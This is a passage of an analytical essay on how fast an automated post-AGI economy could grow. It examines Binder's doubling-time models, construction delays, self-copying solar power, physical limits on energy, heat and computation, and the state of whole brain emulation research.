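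That forecast covers only the next two or three years, so it doesn't contradict a calculation about an economy that has already rebuilt itself for growth. In response to the general worry, Binder argues that chip factories are a small part of the capital an economy needs, and that the economy can make up for long lead times by building more factories at once. He concedes that he hasn't studied the question in detail. His data can't settle it either, because the tables have 398 sectors but the figures for how much capital each sector needs come from only about 70 broader industries. The model therefore gives a chip factory the same capital per dollar of output as the average electronics maker. Of the physical bottlenecks critics have proposed, chip production seems the most likely to matter, particularly if a machine worker needs ten or a hundred times the computing that Binder assumes.

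### Construction delays

A factory produces nothing while it is under construction, and the faster an economy grows, the more this waiting costs. Suppose existing plants can build new ones at a rate k, but each new plant takes T years to come into use. The growth rate g is then the solution of

g = k × e^(−gT)

| Doubling time with no delay | With a one-month delay | With a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
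| 320 days | 341 days | 430 days |
| 51 days | 69 days | 132 days |
| 13 days | 27 days | 73 days |

In the first row, which uses Binder's rate of 0.79, a six-month delay adds about a third to the doubling time. In the last row, the same delay makes the doubling time more than five times as long. The plants' productivity hardly matters there, because almost all the time is spent waiting.

Any published doubling time can therefore be checked against the time needed to build the plants. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and most factories take one to two years. The average delay between installing materials and opening the plant is about half the construction time, because builders install the last materials just before the plant opens. An economy that builds at Tesla's speed therefore has an average delay of nearly three months. An estimate that it doubles every two weeks either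 leaves out construction or assumes a very different kind of factory.

### From today's economy to the fastest-growing one

The rates so far apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and no existing economy does. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery's share of output is 16 times what it is in the United States today, primary metals' share is 11 times and construction's is four times. Like the example with 180 steel mills, the United States has too much of some things for the fastest growth, in its case housing, shops and consumer services.

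The second part of the series models the change with a simplified table of 71 sectors. An imaginary planner moves the economy toward the fastest-growing mix as quickly as possible without letting anyone's present consumption fall. Machinery and metals double within months because the starting amounts are small. Energy takes longest because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. If plants keep today's hours, energy output takes 4.3 years to double the first time, 1.9 the second and 1.5 the third. At emergency hours, the first doubling takes 2.4 years. But with a half-year construction delay, and people saving half of all output, the first doubling again takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. In the August article, Binder summarizes this as about four years for the first doubling and two for the next.

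Tearing down unneeded buildings for their materials would save a few months at most, because most buildings are still in use and houses contain little that is useful in a factory. Raising the savings rate above about 70% of output doesn't help, because the machinery industry can't expand any faster.

These timelines begin at full automation, when AI can run any machine and the first robot factories are open. Binder's model has more than 20 million robots about four years later. According to the consultancy Deloitte, sales of new industrial robots have been flat at roughly 500,000 a year since 2021 and might reach a million a year by 2030. At a million a year, it would take two decades to produce 20 million robots. Binder says that the factories and machines needed to automate production do not yet exist, but readers can easily miss this when someone quotes only the doubling time.

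Starting with little capital causes a shorter delay than one might expect, as long as growth is exponential. Starting with a tenth of the capital adds 2.3/g years, where g is the annual growth rate, or about four years if g is 0.59. In a simpler version of the model, investors put a fixed share of GDP into a separate robot economy. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13%, roughly what the United States now spends on physical capital, and in about twelve years if they invest only 0.1%. So an estimate that wrongly assumes a large stock of robots will usually be wrong by years rather than decades. The error could be larger if the robots can't yet do the work, because exponential growth won't have begun.

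### Who would buy the output

Binder argues, much as Erdil and Besiroglu do, that consumers have enough unmet wants to support a large expansion of the economy, and estimates that raising everyone to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That would account for the first three or four doublings. After that, growth would need some other purpose, such as new kinds of consumption or an arms race.

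People would also have to save far more than they do now. Binder thinks the owners of an automated economy would, because anyone who didn't would soon fall behind. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year by saving all their output, but one saves only half, the other will have more than twice its output after two years. This argument is convincing for rival states and companies, but much less so for a single government or a group of countries that has agreed not to race. By Binder's figures, reinvesting half of all output would give a doubling time of about 20 months. That appears to leave out construction delays, because the row of his table that includes them, the last one, gives 26 months at emergency hours with a similar rate of saving.

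### Changing the production methods

The estimates so far assume that every industry keeps its 2017 methods, with robots replacing workers. Firms chose those methods when labor was expensive and interest rates were low. Other methods would be better with cheap labor and capital that doubles every year. The third part of the series estimates how much they would add to the growth rate, starting from 0.68 a year, which assumes emergency hours and the shortest delays Binder considers feasible.

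Robots don't need offices, payroll departments or cabs on their trucks. Removing everything that exists only for human workers raises the growth rate to 0.88 a year. Binder is most confident about this change. Managing every plant as well as the best ones would help a little. Equipment could also be cheaper and less durable. A machine that lasts 30 years makes little sense in an economy that doubles every year, because the economy would grow a billionfold before the machine wore out. Industries could also go back to using more labor and less machinery. Together, the four changes raise the growth rate to 1.28 a year, a doubling time of six and a half months.

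There is historical evidence for the last of these changes. American firms replaced workers with machines throughout the twentieth century, which raised the capital needed for each unit of output. As a result, the growth rate that the economy could have reached if labor had cost nothing fell by more than half between 1947 and 2017. A steel mill from 1947 needs more workers than a modern one but less equipment, so it would be the better choice if labor cost almost nothing. Binder used a computer to choose the best methods from five different years for the 97 industries whose products he could compare. The resulting growth rate is 1.12 when he uses only the most comparable products and leaves out what exists only for human workers. Including all the products and some of the other changes gives 1.7 to 1.8.

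Binder's overall range is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The lower end is fairly solid, since people have used these methods. The upper end depends on guesses, such as how flimsy each kind of equipment could be. For that, he used an AI model's engineering estimates, with no measurements behind them. The range also assumes fossil fuels. In a version of the model without the human-only equipment, replacing fossil fuels with electricity from today's solar panels cuts the maximum rate from 1.15 to 0.48. The energy supply can therefore cancel out all the gains from better methods elsewhere.

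### How fast an energy system could copy itself

Every sector sets its own limit on growth. For energy, the limit depends on the energy payback time, which is how long an energy system takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that relies on such panels can't grow by more than a tenth a day, even if nothing else limits it, so it needs at least 6.9 days to double. The doubling time is shorter than the payback time because new panels start producing energy for further panels right away. Today's large solar installations take about a year to produce as much energy as was used to make their materials.

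In the fourth part of the series, Binder designs a solar power system that would copy itself as fast as possible. Most of the material in a modern panel is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors, but Binder's panel has to last only one year. It is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square meter, which machines would unroll across the ground and fasten with steel staples. Two very thin layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light well, generate the power. Iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning rust into iron, supply electricity at night.

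A square meter of this film takes about 4.1 megajoules to make and delivers an average of 40 watts, so it recovers that energy in a little over a day. The full system, with storage and power lines 1,000 kilometers long, takes 10.4 days to recover the energy used to make it, and cables, converters and pylons account for nearly two-thirds of that time.

The factories that make all this also take energy to build. Normally a manufacturer can spread that cost over decades of output. In an economy growing at rate g, however, the average age of a factory is only 1/g, so the faster the growth, the more factory energy each new panel has to carry. The payback time becomes 10.4 + 154g days, with g measured per day. Setting growth equal to one divided by the payback time gives

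154g² + 10.4g = 1

and so g is about 0.054 a day, or 20 a year.

| What the limit includes | Fastest growth rate per year | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Panels, lines and batteries | 35 | 7 days |
| Energy to build the factories as well | 20 | 13 days |
| Delays in production and construction as well | 16 | 16 days |

Other versions of the design, with shorter lines or no batteries, give 9 to 23 days. With up to 12 days of transport at every step of the supply chain, the range is about 10 days to a month. If the factories needed as much capital as today's do, the 13 days in the second row would rise to 32.

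These figures are limits on how fast the energy supply could grow, not forecasts of economic growth. With present-day methods, making energy free raises the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel then become the constraint. Those industries could improve as well, and Binder doubts that mining and smelting would slow growth much. But he thinks robots, vehicles and chips, for which no comparable estimate exists, might slow it, because their supply chains are much longer and their minimum requirements are hard to work out from basic physics.

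The design also needs technology that doesn't yet exist at scale. Nobody mass-produces the two-layer perovskite cells. One of the battery's catalysts has to last a year, but tests have only shown it lasting hundreds of hours. The factories would take two to five weeks to build, which is plausible only with plentiful robot labor and very light construction. A month is a more cautious figure than ten days, but even a month assumes decades of engineering progress.

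The economist Carsten Herrmann-Pillath argues that physics rules out explosive growth altogether. In *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025), he points out that computers must use energy and give off heat to process information, that more efficient computers tend to get more use, and that faster product cycles would consume more materials. All of this may be true, but it doesn't give a growth rate. By Binder's figures, a server that draws 12 kilowatts does the work of 130 people, or about 92 watts per person, which is roughly what a human body uses. The minimum energy that thermodynamics allows for making the materials in his solar power system is about a third of what current processes would need. Physics therefore doesn't prevent an energy system from doubling in weeks. The critique is stronger on how large an economy the planet could support than on how fast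 it could grow.

### From directed workers to nanotechnology

Forethought's paper on the industrial explosion, by Davidson and Hadshar, covers a longer period with much rougher methods. It divides the change into three stages. In the first, people still do the physical work, but AI tells them how to do it better. In the second, robots do this work, and robot factories build more robot factories. In the third, the machines become microscopic.

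The paper estimates that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. Better instructions might make workers twice as productive, better management might make firms three times as productive, and people who lose office jobs might double the manual workforce. This estimate is probably too high. In the standard growth model, doubling both the number of workers and their productivity raises output only about 2.5-fold, because they still share the same equipment, though extra shifts could improve on that. The threefold gain from management looks even less likely. Binder estimates that the best plants get about 50% more from their inputs than the average plant, and that AI could close only about a third of the gap, a gain of about 12%. These two changes reduce the estimate from tenfold to less than threefold.

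For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time of robots in two ways. The first uses US manufacturers, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital and so could replace their capital in about two years. Running day and night under expert AI management would shorten this. In the second, a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 of work a year pays for itself in five months. New factories would raise the cost, especially if builders had to finish them in weeks, while cheap AI labor would lower it. Both methods give a doubling time of about a year or less, although their final estimate in the appendix is "a few years."

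The first method treats a payback time as a doubling time. If manufacturers reinvested continuously, new capital would help to build more capital, and the doubling time would be 1.4 years instead of two. This error lengthens the estimated doubling time, but leaving out wear and the cost of labor shortens it. The agreement with Binder's figure of about a year also provides less support than it seems to, because Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the method.

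Growth would then accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. In other industries, costs have typically halved after production doubled between one and ten times. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the robot population would grow about 33,000-fold in just under six years, and the next doubling would take 11 days. This calculation leaves out construction delays, which by then would almost entirely determine how fast robots could multiply. If the most favorable cost trend continued until robots used 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, their number would double in under a second. No factory could be built in that time, so the trend must fail well before then.

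### Biology as evidence

Living things show that some complex machines can copy themselves quickly. Bacteria can double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Forethought takes days or weeks as the limit on doubling time for advanced robots, because flies and rats have brains and can behave in fairly sophisticated ways.

A rat doesn't make its own food, so its six-week doubling time should be compared with that of a robot factory that receives finished parts from outside. Algae are a fairer comparison, because they build themselves from sunlight, air and dissolved minerals, and the fastest of them double every couple of hours. But algae can't generate electricity, send energy over long distances or hold up a large structure, so Binder concludes that nothing like them could power an economy.

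Nanotechnology would, in principle, combine the speed of algae with the abilities of industry. Small machines can work faster and have more surface for their size to take in materials. They would still need batteries to store power overnight and conductors to move it across a country, as Binder's solar power system does, so he expects the energy supply to take weeks to double. If tiny machines could do everything on the spot, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days. These estimates consider only the limit set by energy, and they don't show that anyone could build such machines.

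One reader commenting on Forethought's paper proposed a biological shortcut in which AI would design insects that double in number every two days and then merge into 100-kilogram workers, much as a caterpillar's tissues rearrange themselves into a butterfly. A thousand insects would produce enough living material for ten billion workers after 100 days. The arithmetic is correct if food is unlimited. Another reader answered that designing such creatures would require a superhuman understanding of biology, and that an AI with that understanding would make the question of robot factories irrelevant. This reply is persuasive for near-term AI. The proposal shows how quickly exponential growth adds up, but it gives no evidence that such insects could be designed.

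### Possibility and likelihood

All of this depends partly on whether people allow it. Like Erdil and Besiroglu, Binder doubts that regulation could stop an industrial explosion, and he adds that robot factories could operate almost anywhere. However, to start an industrial explosion, a country would need advanced chips as well as land and minerals, and a single company, ASML, makes the machines that print those chips. This bottleneck might slow growth, but it would also give governments a way to control it, at least until someone built a second supply chain.

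Other skeptics argue from past growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that sustaining 3% growth in a rich economy is already so hard that much higher rates are difficult to believe. But past growth comes from economies that couldn't manufacture workers, so it is weak evidence against Binder's calculation. He also allows for a few jobs that machines can't do. If people had to do one task in twenty, output could still rise 20-fold, as in the weak-link bound with an elasticity near zero.

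Like 80,000 Hours, Binder thinks that predictions of slow growth are really predictions that full automation won't happen. His tables support this as far as physical constraints go, since no combination of delays and mining costs in them brings growth down to near 3%. The claim is less fair to economists who expect slow growth because people will consume most of the output or governments will forbid the factories.

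Vasco Grilo reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, and commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood." A doubling time of a year is a conditional estimate. A forecast would also need a probability and a date for the condition, which Binder's tables don't give. Binder writes that no one knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

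## How many doublings physics leaves room for

A robot economy that doubled every year could not do so for long, because each doubling would bring it closer to some physical limit. The number of doublings left is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of that limit to the present level. Multiplying this number by the doubling time gives the longest that exponential growth can last.

People now use energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts, or 18 trillion watts. By Binder's figures, covering all the world's land with his lightweight solar panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts. That is 333 times present use, or 8.4 doublings. The Sun's whole output, 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, is about 21 trillion times present use, or 44 doublings. In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Thomas Murphy also considers the galaxy's roughly 100 billion stars, which would bring the total to 81 doublings.

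| Ceiling on energy use | Doublings left | Doubling every 30 years | Doubling every year | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on all land | 8.4 | 250 years | 8.4 years | 8.4 months |
| The Sun's whole output | 44 | 1,300 years | 44 years | 3.7 years |
| All the stars in the galaxy | 81 | 2,400 years | 81 years | 6.7 years |

A doubling every 30 years is growth of 2.3% a year, roughly the pace of energy use over the past century.

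The number of doublings doesn't change much if the estimated ceiling is somewhat wrong. By Murphy's figures, the sunlight reaching the Earth is nearly ten thousand times present energy use. That is about ten times Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate, but the difference adds only 3.3 doublings. Solar panels are unlikely to cover all the land, but covering a tenth of it would still leave room for five doublings. An error of 3.3 doublings amounts to a century of growth at the present rate, or little more than three months at one doubling a month.

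The last row of the table is impossible at any of these speeds. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, point out that reaching the far end of the galaxy would take at least 60,000 years at the speed of light. A civilization that spreads in all directions at that speed occupies a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time. After t years, the volume is growing at a rate of 3/t, which is 3% a year after a century, 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.03% after ten thousand. Stars are unevenly distributed, so the energy supply would not grow this smoothly, but any steady exponential growth must eventually exceed it.

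### Heat and materials on Earth

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer planet radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. With Murphy's constants filled in, the average surface temperature in kelvin is

T = 255 × (1 + P/123,000)^(1/4) + 33

where P is the heat people release, in terawatts, and 123,000 terawatts is the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The 33 degrees at the end are a simple allowance for greenhouse gases.

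| Heat released | Doublings from today | Warming from the heat alone |
|---|---|---|
| 18 terawatts | 0 | 0.01°C |
| 1,800 terawatts | 6.6 | 0.9°C |
| 6,000 terawatts | 8.4 | 3°C |
| 18,000 terawatts | 10 | 9°C |
| About 260,000 terawatts | 14 | Water boils |

Real warming would probably be greater, since the formula leaves out feedbacks such as melting ice, which darkens the planet. At 2.3% growth, the oceans would boil in a little over 400 years. Murphy uses this result to show that energy use on Earth can't keep growing at its past rate, not to predict what will happen.

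Fossil fuels and nuclear power add heat to the planet, while solar power mostly redirects heat that was arriving anyway. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) therefore calls solar power thermodynamically safe, but panels on such a scale could still cause warming by absorbing more sunlight than the ground beneath them. Binder's panels receive about 200 watts of sunlight per square meter and deliver 40 as electricity. If they reflected ten percentage points less sunlight than the ground, they would absorb an extra 20 watts, or one watt of new heat for every two watts of electricity. Covering all land with them would then cause about 1.5°C of warming, compared with 3°C for the same amount of energy from fusion.

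Zhu and Zhu expect heat to become the main bottleneck for AI within decades if computing keeps growing exponentially. DSHR's Blog (2026) discusses a similar "Kelvin limit" on data centers and includes a projection that AI will use as much electricity as the rest of the world combined by about 2050. But that much electricity would be only a few terawatts, and by Murphy's formula its heat would warm the planet by less than a hundredth of a degree. Waste heat becomes a serious constraint only after total energy use doubles six or seven more times, which would take two centuries at the present pace but less than seven years if energy use doubled annually.

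Some materials would run short sooner. At 100 terawatts, only two and a half doublings from today, Binder's solar power system would need more iodine and cesium than the world's known reserves. Seawater contains far more iodine, at a higher cost, and other panel designs could probably do without cesium. Binder's table implies that copper would begin to run short before panels covered most of the land, which is earlier than he writes. The system needs 884 million tonnes of copper per petawatt, while known reserves are 980 million tonnes and the wider estimate of resources is 1,500 million. The copper needed would therefore exceed the wider estimate at 1.7 petawatts, with panels on less than a third of the land.

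Reserves are deposits that companies can profitably mine at present prices, so they usually grow when prices rise. Aluminum, which already carries the power over long distances in Binder's design, could also replace much of the copper. In his interview with Moorhouse, Binder argues that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier. That seems right for any one element, though each substitution takes time and may make the system heavier. Without a substitute for copper, about two of the 8.4 doublings would be lost.

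### The limits on computing

Better computers can do more with the same energy, so computation has more room to grow than energy use does. The best-known limit comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer. When a computer erases a bit, the lost information has to go somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The minimum is

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature this is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one watt could erase at most about 350 billion billion bits a second. (Some papers print 4 × 10⁻²¹, which leaves out the ln 2.)

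*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) puts today's logic gates typically at 100,000 times this minimum. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give a range of about 35,000 to 35 million times, or 15 to 25 doublings.

Ordinary chips can achieve only some of those doublings. A switch that operates reliably needs perhaps 10 to 100 times the minimum energy, and the chip also has to charge the wires between its switches. Allowing for both, Ho and colleagues estimate that the best possible chip of the present kind would be about 207 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, which amounts to 7.7 doublings, give or take about two. At the recent pace of one doubling every 2.7 years, chips would reach that limit about 21 years after the H100. Memory has its own limits. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access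 Memory Cells* (2025) reports an experiment in which erasing standard silicon memory cells took more than Landauer's minimum energy, however slowly the experimenters did it.

These limits also determine how cheap computing can become. An H100 cost about $30,000, and powering it for five years costs about $3,000. Even if chips became free, computing could become only about 2,300 times cheaper at constant electricity prices. Independent gains in energy and chip efficiency multiply, so eight doublings of each allow 16 doublings of total computation, and more if computers take a growing share of the energy.

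Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could in principle do any calculation in reversible steps, which erase nothing. Ho and colleagues leave such machines out because they would require a very different kind of chip. But even a reversible computer needs energy to work quickly. Hans Bremermann proposed an early limit of this kind, though critics objected that he had misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd uses a later theorem to show that a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. One kilogram of matter, with all its mass converted to energy, could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

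Lloyd doesn't expect anyone to build such a machine. Its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, and correcting its errors could take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's whole output. For a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus, Lloyd estimates about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. If each of those takes about ten thousand elementary steps, speed could double some 70 times before reaching the limit for ordinary matter and 105 times before reaching the ultimate limit. But if every operation at the ordinary-matter limit erased a bit, the kilogram would give off over 150 times as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun. Unless reversible computing worked almost perfectly, energy and cooling would stop progress long before the quantum speed limit did.

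### Why present growth can't last

Economic growth is harder to compare with a physical limit because output is a measure of value. Hanson makes the comparison by calculating how much value each atom would have to provide. In *Limits to growth* (2009), which Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) quotes at length, he supposes that the economy keeps doubling every 15 years. After ten thousand years it would be 10²⁰⁰ times its present size. The galaxy has about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living.

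Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, makes the same argument with growth of only 2% a year. After 8,200 years, the economy would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times as large, which means several of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy. Sandberg and Manheim ask what growth rate the galaxy could support over the next 100,000 years. Suppose people instantly turned the galaxy's entire mass into human beings, each producing a million dollars' worth of goods and services a year. The return on everything people could invest today would average 0.08% a year. If each person instead produced 10¹⁰⁰ dollars a year, the average return would still be only 0.3%.

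These calculations are a strong reason to think that growth of a few percent a year is temporary, but they are almost no help in forecasting this century, because the limit is thousands of years away at present growth rates. Karnofsky goes further and says we should be ready for stagnation, explosion or collapse. The arithmetic is compatible with all three, but also with another five hundred years of 2% growth.

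### Whether value can grow without more matter

The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2009) that "Economics is about value, not matter." If people accept virtual goods as substitutes for real ones, a shortage of atoms need not stop them from becoming richer. In a second Econlib post, he imagined a universe with one person and one excellent virtual reality machine, in which anything the person thinks of happens, and asked why we shouldn't call that person infinitely rich.

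Hanson replied that people would not value such experiences nearly enough. Karnofsky, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, shows how much they would have to value them. If one experience were worth 10⁷¹ times the world's present annual output, a person indifferent to risk would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10⁷¹ chance of having it. Karnofsky then supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth a whole year of world output, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person enjoying a year of such seconds. Growth of 2% would reach even that level in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky's own figure is 9,150, because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.)

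Murphy answers the objection with less extreme numbers. If energy and materials stop growing when they account for half the economy, while total output keeps growing at 2.3% a year, their share falls to 5% after a century and 0.5% after two. Food and energy would then be almost free, which Murphy thinks is absurd because one person could buy the whole supply and raise the price. That part of the argument is weak. Food is essential, yet it already takes a small share of spending in rich countries, and competition usually prevents anyone from cornering the supply.

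A better version uses the elasticity of substitution. Suppose half of spending goes to virtual goods, and their supply becomes unlimited while the supply of physical goods stays fixed. By the weak-link formula, if the elasticity between the two is 0.5, total output can at most double. At 0.9 it can rise about 500-fold, and at one or above there is no limit. Caplan's argument therefore requires virtual goods to be very good substitutes for physical ones, even for people who already have enormous amounts of virtual goods, and nobody has evidence about people in that situation.

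Physics alone doesn't settle whether 2% annual growth could last 100,000 years. Sandberg and Manheim calculate that the galaxy could store at most 10¹³⁴ bits, which makes value finite if minds have to represent it. But those bits could record a number with 3 × 10¹³³ digits, and that much growth would multiply value by a number with only about 860 digits. Karnofsky concedes that he hasn't proved such growth impossible.

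Caplan is right that no one can calculate a maximum GDP from a count of atoms. But his objection doesn't apply to limits on energy, robots or computation, which are measured in physical units. Virtual worlds also use computation, so its limit would eventually force people to choose between running more minds and giving existing minds richer experiences.

### Why a very fast era must be short

Distant physical limits leave room for fast growth but do not cause it. The Sun's output is 21 trillion times present energy use, but we cannot infer from that ratio whether people will capture it in forty years or never try. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts much the same limits as Hanson and Karnofsky, yet considers it quite possible that economic growth peaked in the 1960s.

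The physical ceiling limits how long a given pace of doubling can last. If Binder's range of four to eight months per doubling applied to energy use, solar panels would cover all land within three to six years. At Hanson's estimate of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, this would take less than five months, and capturing the Sun's whole output would take one to two years. The one-to-two-year figure is hardly credible, because machines take months to travel between planets, and such delays would slow the doublings. Karnofsky calculates that even if the limit were all the atoms in the galaxy, yearly doublings could last at most about 250 years and monthly doublings about 20 years. By the same arithmetic, an economy run by emulations could be very brief in calendar time if it grew that fast.

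Growth would probably slow before it reached a ceiling, as the best sites and ores ran out, but the ceiling might seem far off until shortly beforehand. If solar power doubled every year until panels covered all the land, they would cover about 6% of it four years before the end and half of it one year before.

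## When brain emulations could arrive and what they would cost to run

For whole brain emulation, the onset is the date when someone first runs a human brain as software. The pace is how fast the emulation thinks and how quickly its owner can add copies. The ceiling is the highest speed and lowest cost that any hardware could allow. A supercomputer that can simulate 86 billion neurons doesn't bring the onset much closer if nobody can determine how the neurons in a particular brain connect and behave.

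An emulation requires a scan of one brain's wiring, probably including the molecules at each connection, to capture what is specific to that person. It also requires a model of how neurons respond to their inputs and change with experience, so that a computer can simulate the brain's activity from the scan.

### What counts as an emulation

In their 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom distinguished emulation, which produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, from simulation, which can produce them by any means. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al.) keeps the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make something up. An emulation would either recall the event or report that it had no memory of it.

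Under the minimum standard in the web edition of the report *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), an emulation must include nearly all of the brain's neurons, an accurate map of their connections and a variety of cell types. It must also have at least a simple model of each neuron and follow activity on the timescale of individual spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons send.

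This standard doesn't include learning, so a model could meet it and never form a new memory. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons sets more requirements, including hormones and changes in wiring, and says that no existing model of any animal meets them all. Forecasters should state which standard they are using when they predict the first human emulation, because one that can't learn might arrive years before one that could hold a job.

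### From the 2008 roadmap to the 2025 report

The roadmap's estimates of the computing power needed to run a human brain range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on how much biological detail matters. The highest estimate is about 50 doublings above the lowest, so if computing prices halve every two and a half years, as Erdil and Besiroglu expect, that much computing power would fall to a given price about 125 years later. The largest supercomputers have since become more than a thousand times faster than the lowest estimate requires, but Zanichelli and colleagues still call the requirement "radically uncertain."

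Measurement has advanced more clearly. Researchers can now record data from living neurons about 100 times as fast as in 2008. They have also mapped the complete wiring of adult fruit flies, which have about 140,000 neurons, whereas they had previously mapped only that of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300. In today's money, the worm's 1986 wiring diagram cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100. The cost per neuron has therefore halved 7.4 times in roughly 39 years, or about every five years.

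Schons expects costs to fall much faster. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading, in which people check the computer's tracing of each neuron. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million would be enough. Laboratories can swell brain tissue to twenty times its normal size, so the connections are visible under an ordinary light microscope. They can also give each neuron its own color with protein "barcodes," and an AI system called PATHFINDER does much of the proofreading.

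| Cost per neuron | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| $16,500 (worm, 1986) | $1.2 trillion | $1.4 quadrillion |
| $100 (recent zebrafish) | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1.43 (Schons's mouse estimate) | $100 million | $123 billion |

Scaling by the number of neurons is crude, because tracing a large neuron takes more work than tracing a small one. Scaling Schons's estimate by volume instead gives about $240 billion for a human brain. The $100 million figure may also be optimistic. Schons reports that PATHFINDER handles about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour, so a mouse brain would take about seven million hours. If those are hours of human work, proofreading alone would cost about $70 million at the $10 an hour that Zanichelli and colleagues assume for proofreaders.

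Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a full mouse program would cost between $100 million and about $1 billion. They cite an estimate that imaging a human brain would occupy 30,000 electron microscopes for a decade. The largest piece of human brain imaged in this detail is about a cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of the whole. In the original release, people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

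### Why data are the bottleneck

Computers are already powerful enough to emulate the worm. According to Schons, one chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, and the worm's wiring has been public since 1986. But the best recordings capture only about half of its neurons, for a few minutes, in worms that can't move.

A wiring diagram shows the number of synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal) between each pair of neurons, but not the strength of each synapse, how easily each neuron fires, or how hormones and other chemicals change both. Recording neurons without intervening often isn't enough to work out these values, because many different combinations produce the same activity. Researchers have to stimulate or silence particular neurons and see what changes. They can do this across the whole nervous system of a small animal, but Zanichelli and colleagues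 expect it to remain infeasible for the human brain. The values for a human emulation would therefore have to be inferred mostly from scans of dead tissue.

It is not yet known whether that is possible. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, propose training an AI system on pieces of tissue that researchers stimulate and record while alive, then image together with their molecules. Some evidence suggests this could work, since the size of a synapse predicts much of its strength in some types of neuron. But synapses that look alike can behave differently, and nobody has the necessary data. Kording and colleagues estimate that useful results would require measurements on hundreds of types of synapse, under several conditions each. They suggest starting with the retina, where the input is light and scientists already know the cell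 types well, and they would consider the program a failure if the method failed even there.

### What recent experiments showed

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, October 2026) tested how much a fruit fly's wiring alone can do. The researchers turned the map of one fly's brain and nerve cord into a network of 172,433 simple neurons, took the neurons' settings from an earlier model without adjusting them, and connected the network to a simulated body. Twenty simulated flies, differing only in their random inputs and starting conditions, searched nine arenas containing 32 odor sources and reached 95% of the sources. When the researchers shuffled the connections but kept each neuron's number and type of connections, the flies reached 18%. When they replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off,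 the flies reached 2%.

This is good evidence that the particular wiring matters, but the result is far from an emulated fly. The researchers wrote one rule to convert odors and approaching objects into activity in the sensory neurons, and another to convert activity in the leg neurons into steps. Of 15 pathways whose function biologists know, only seven passed every test. Even among those seven, a neuron that turns a real fly toward one side would turn the simulated fly the other way.

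In the network, any odor also activated 68% of the cells in the fly's main center for learning about smells, compared with 5–10% in a real fly. Minnick and colleagues had to weaken one class of connections to 15% of its original strength before the simulated flies could learn to avoid a particular odor.

At the other extreme, in *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a network of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer. They say this makes human-brain models practical for studying brain disorders. They demonstrated that a machine can run a network of this size, but the network's wiring comes from probabilities based on MRI scans, which can't show individual neurons, and its synapses never change.

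The simulator saves memory by using a random-number generator to recreate a neuron's synapses each time the neuron fires, instead of storing them. This works only because the synapses are random and fixed. An emulation would have to store a real person's synapses and update them as the person learned.

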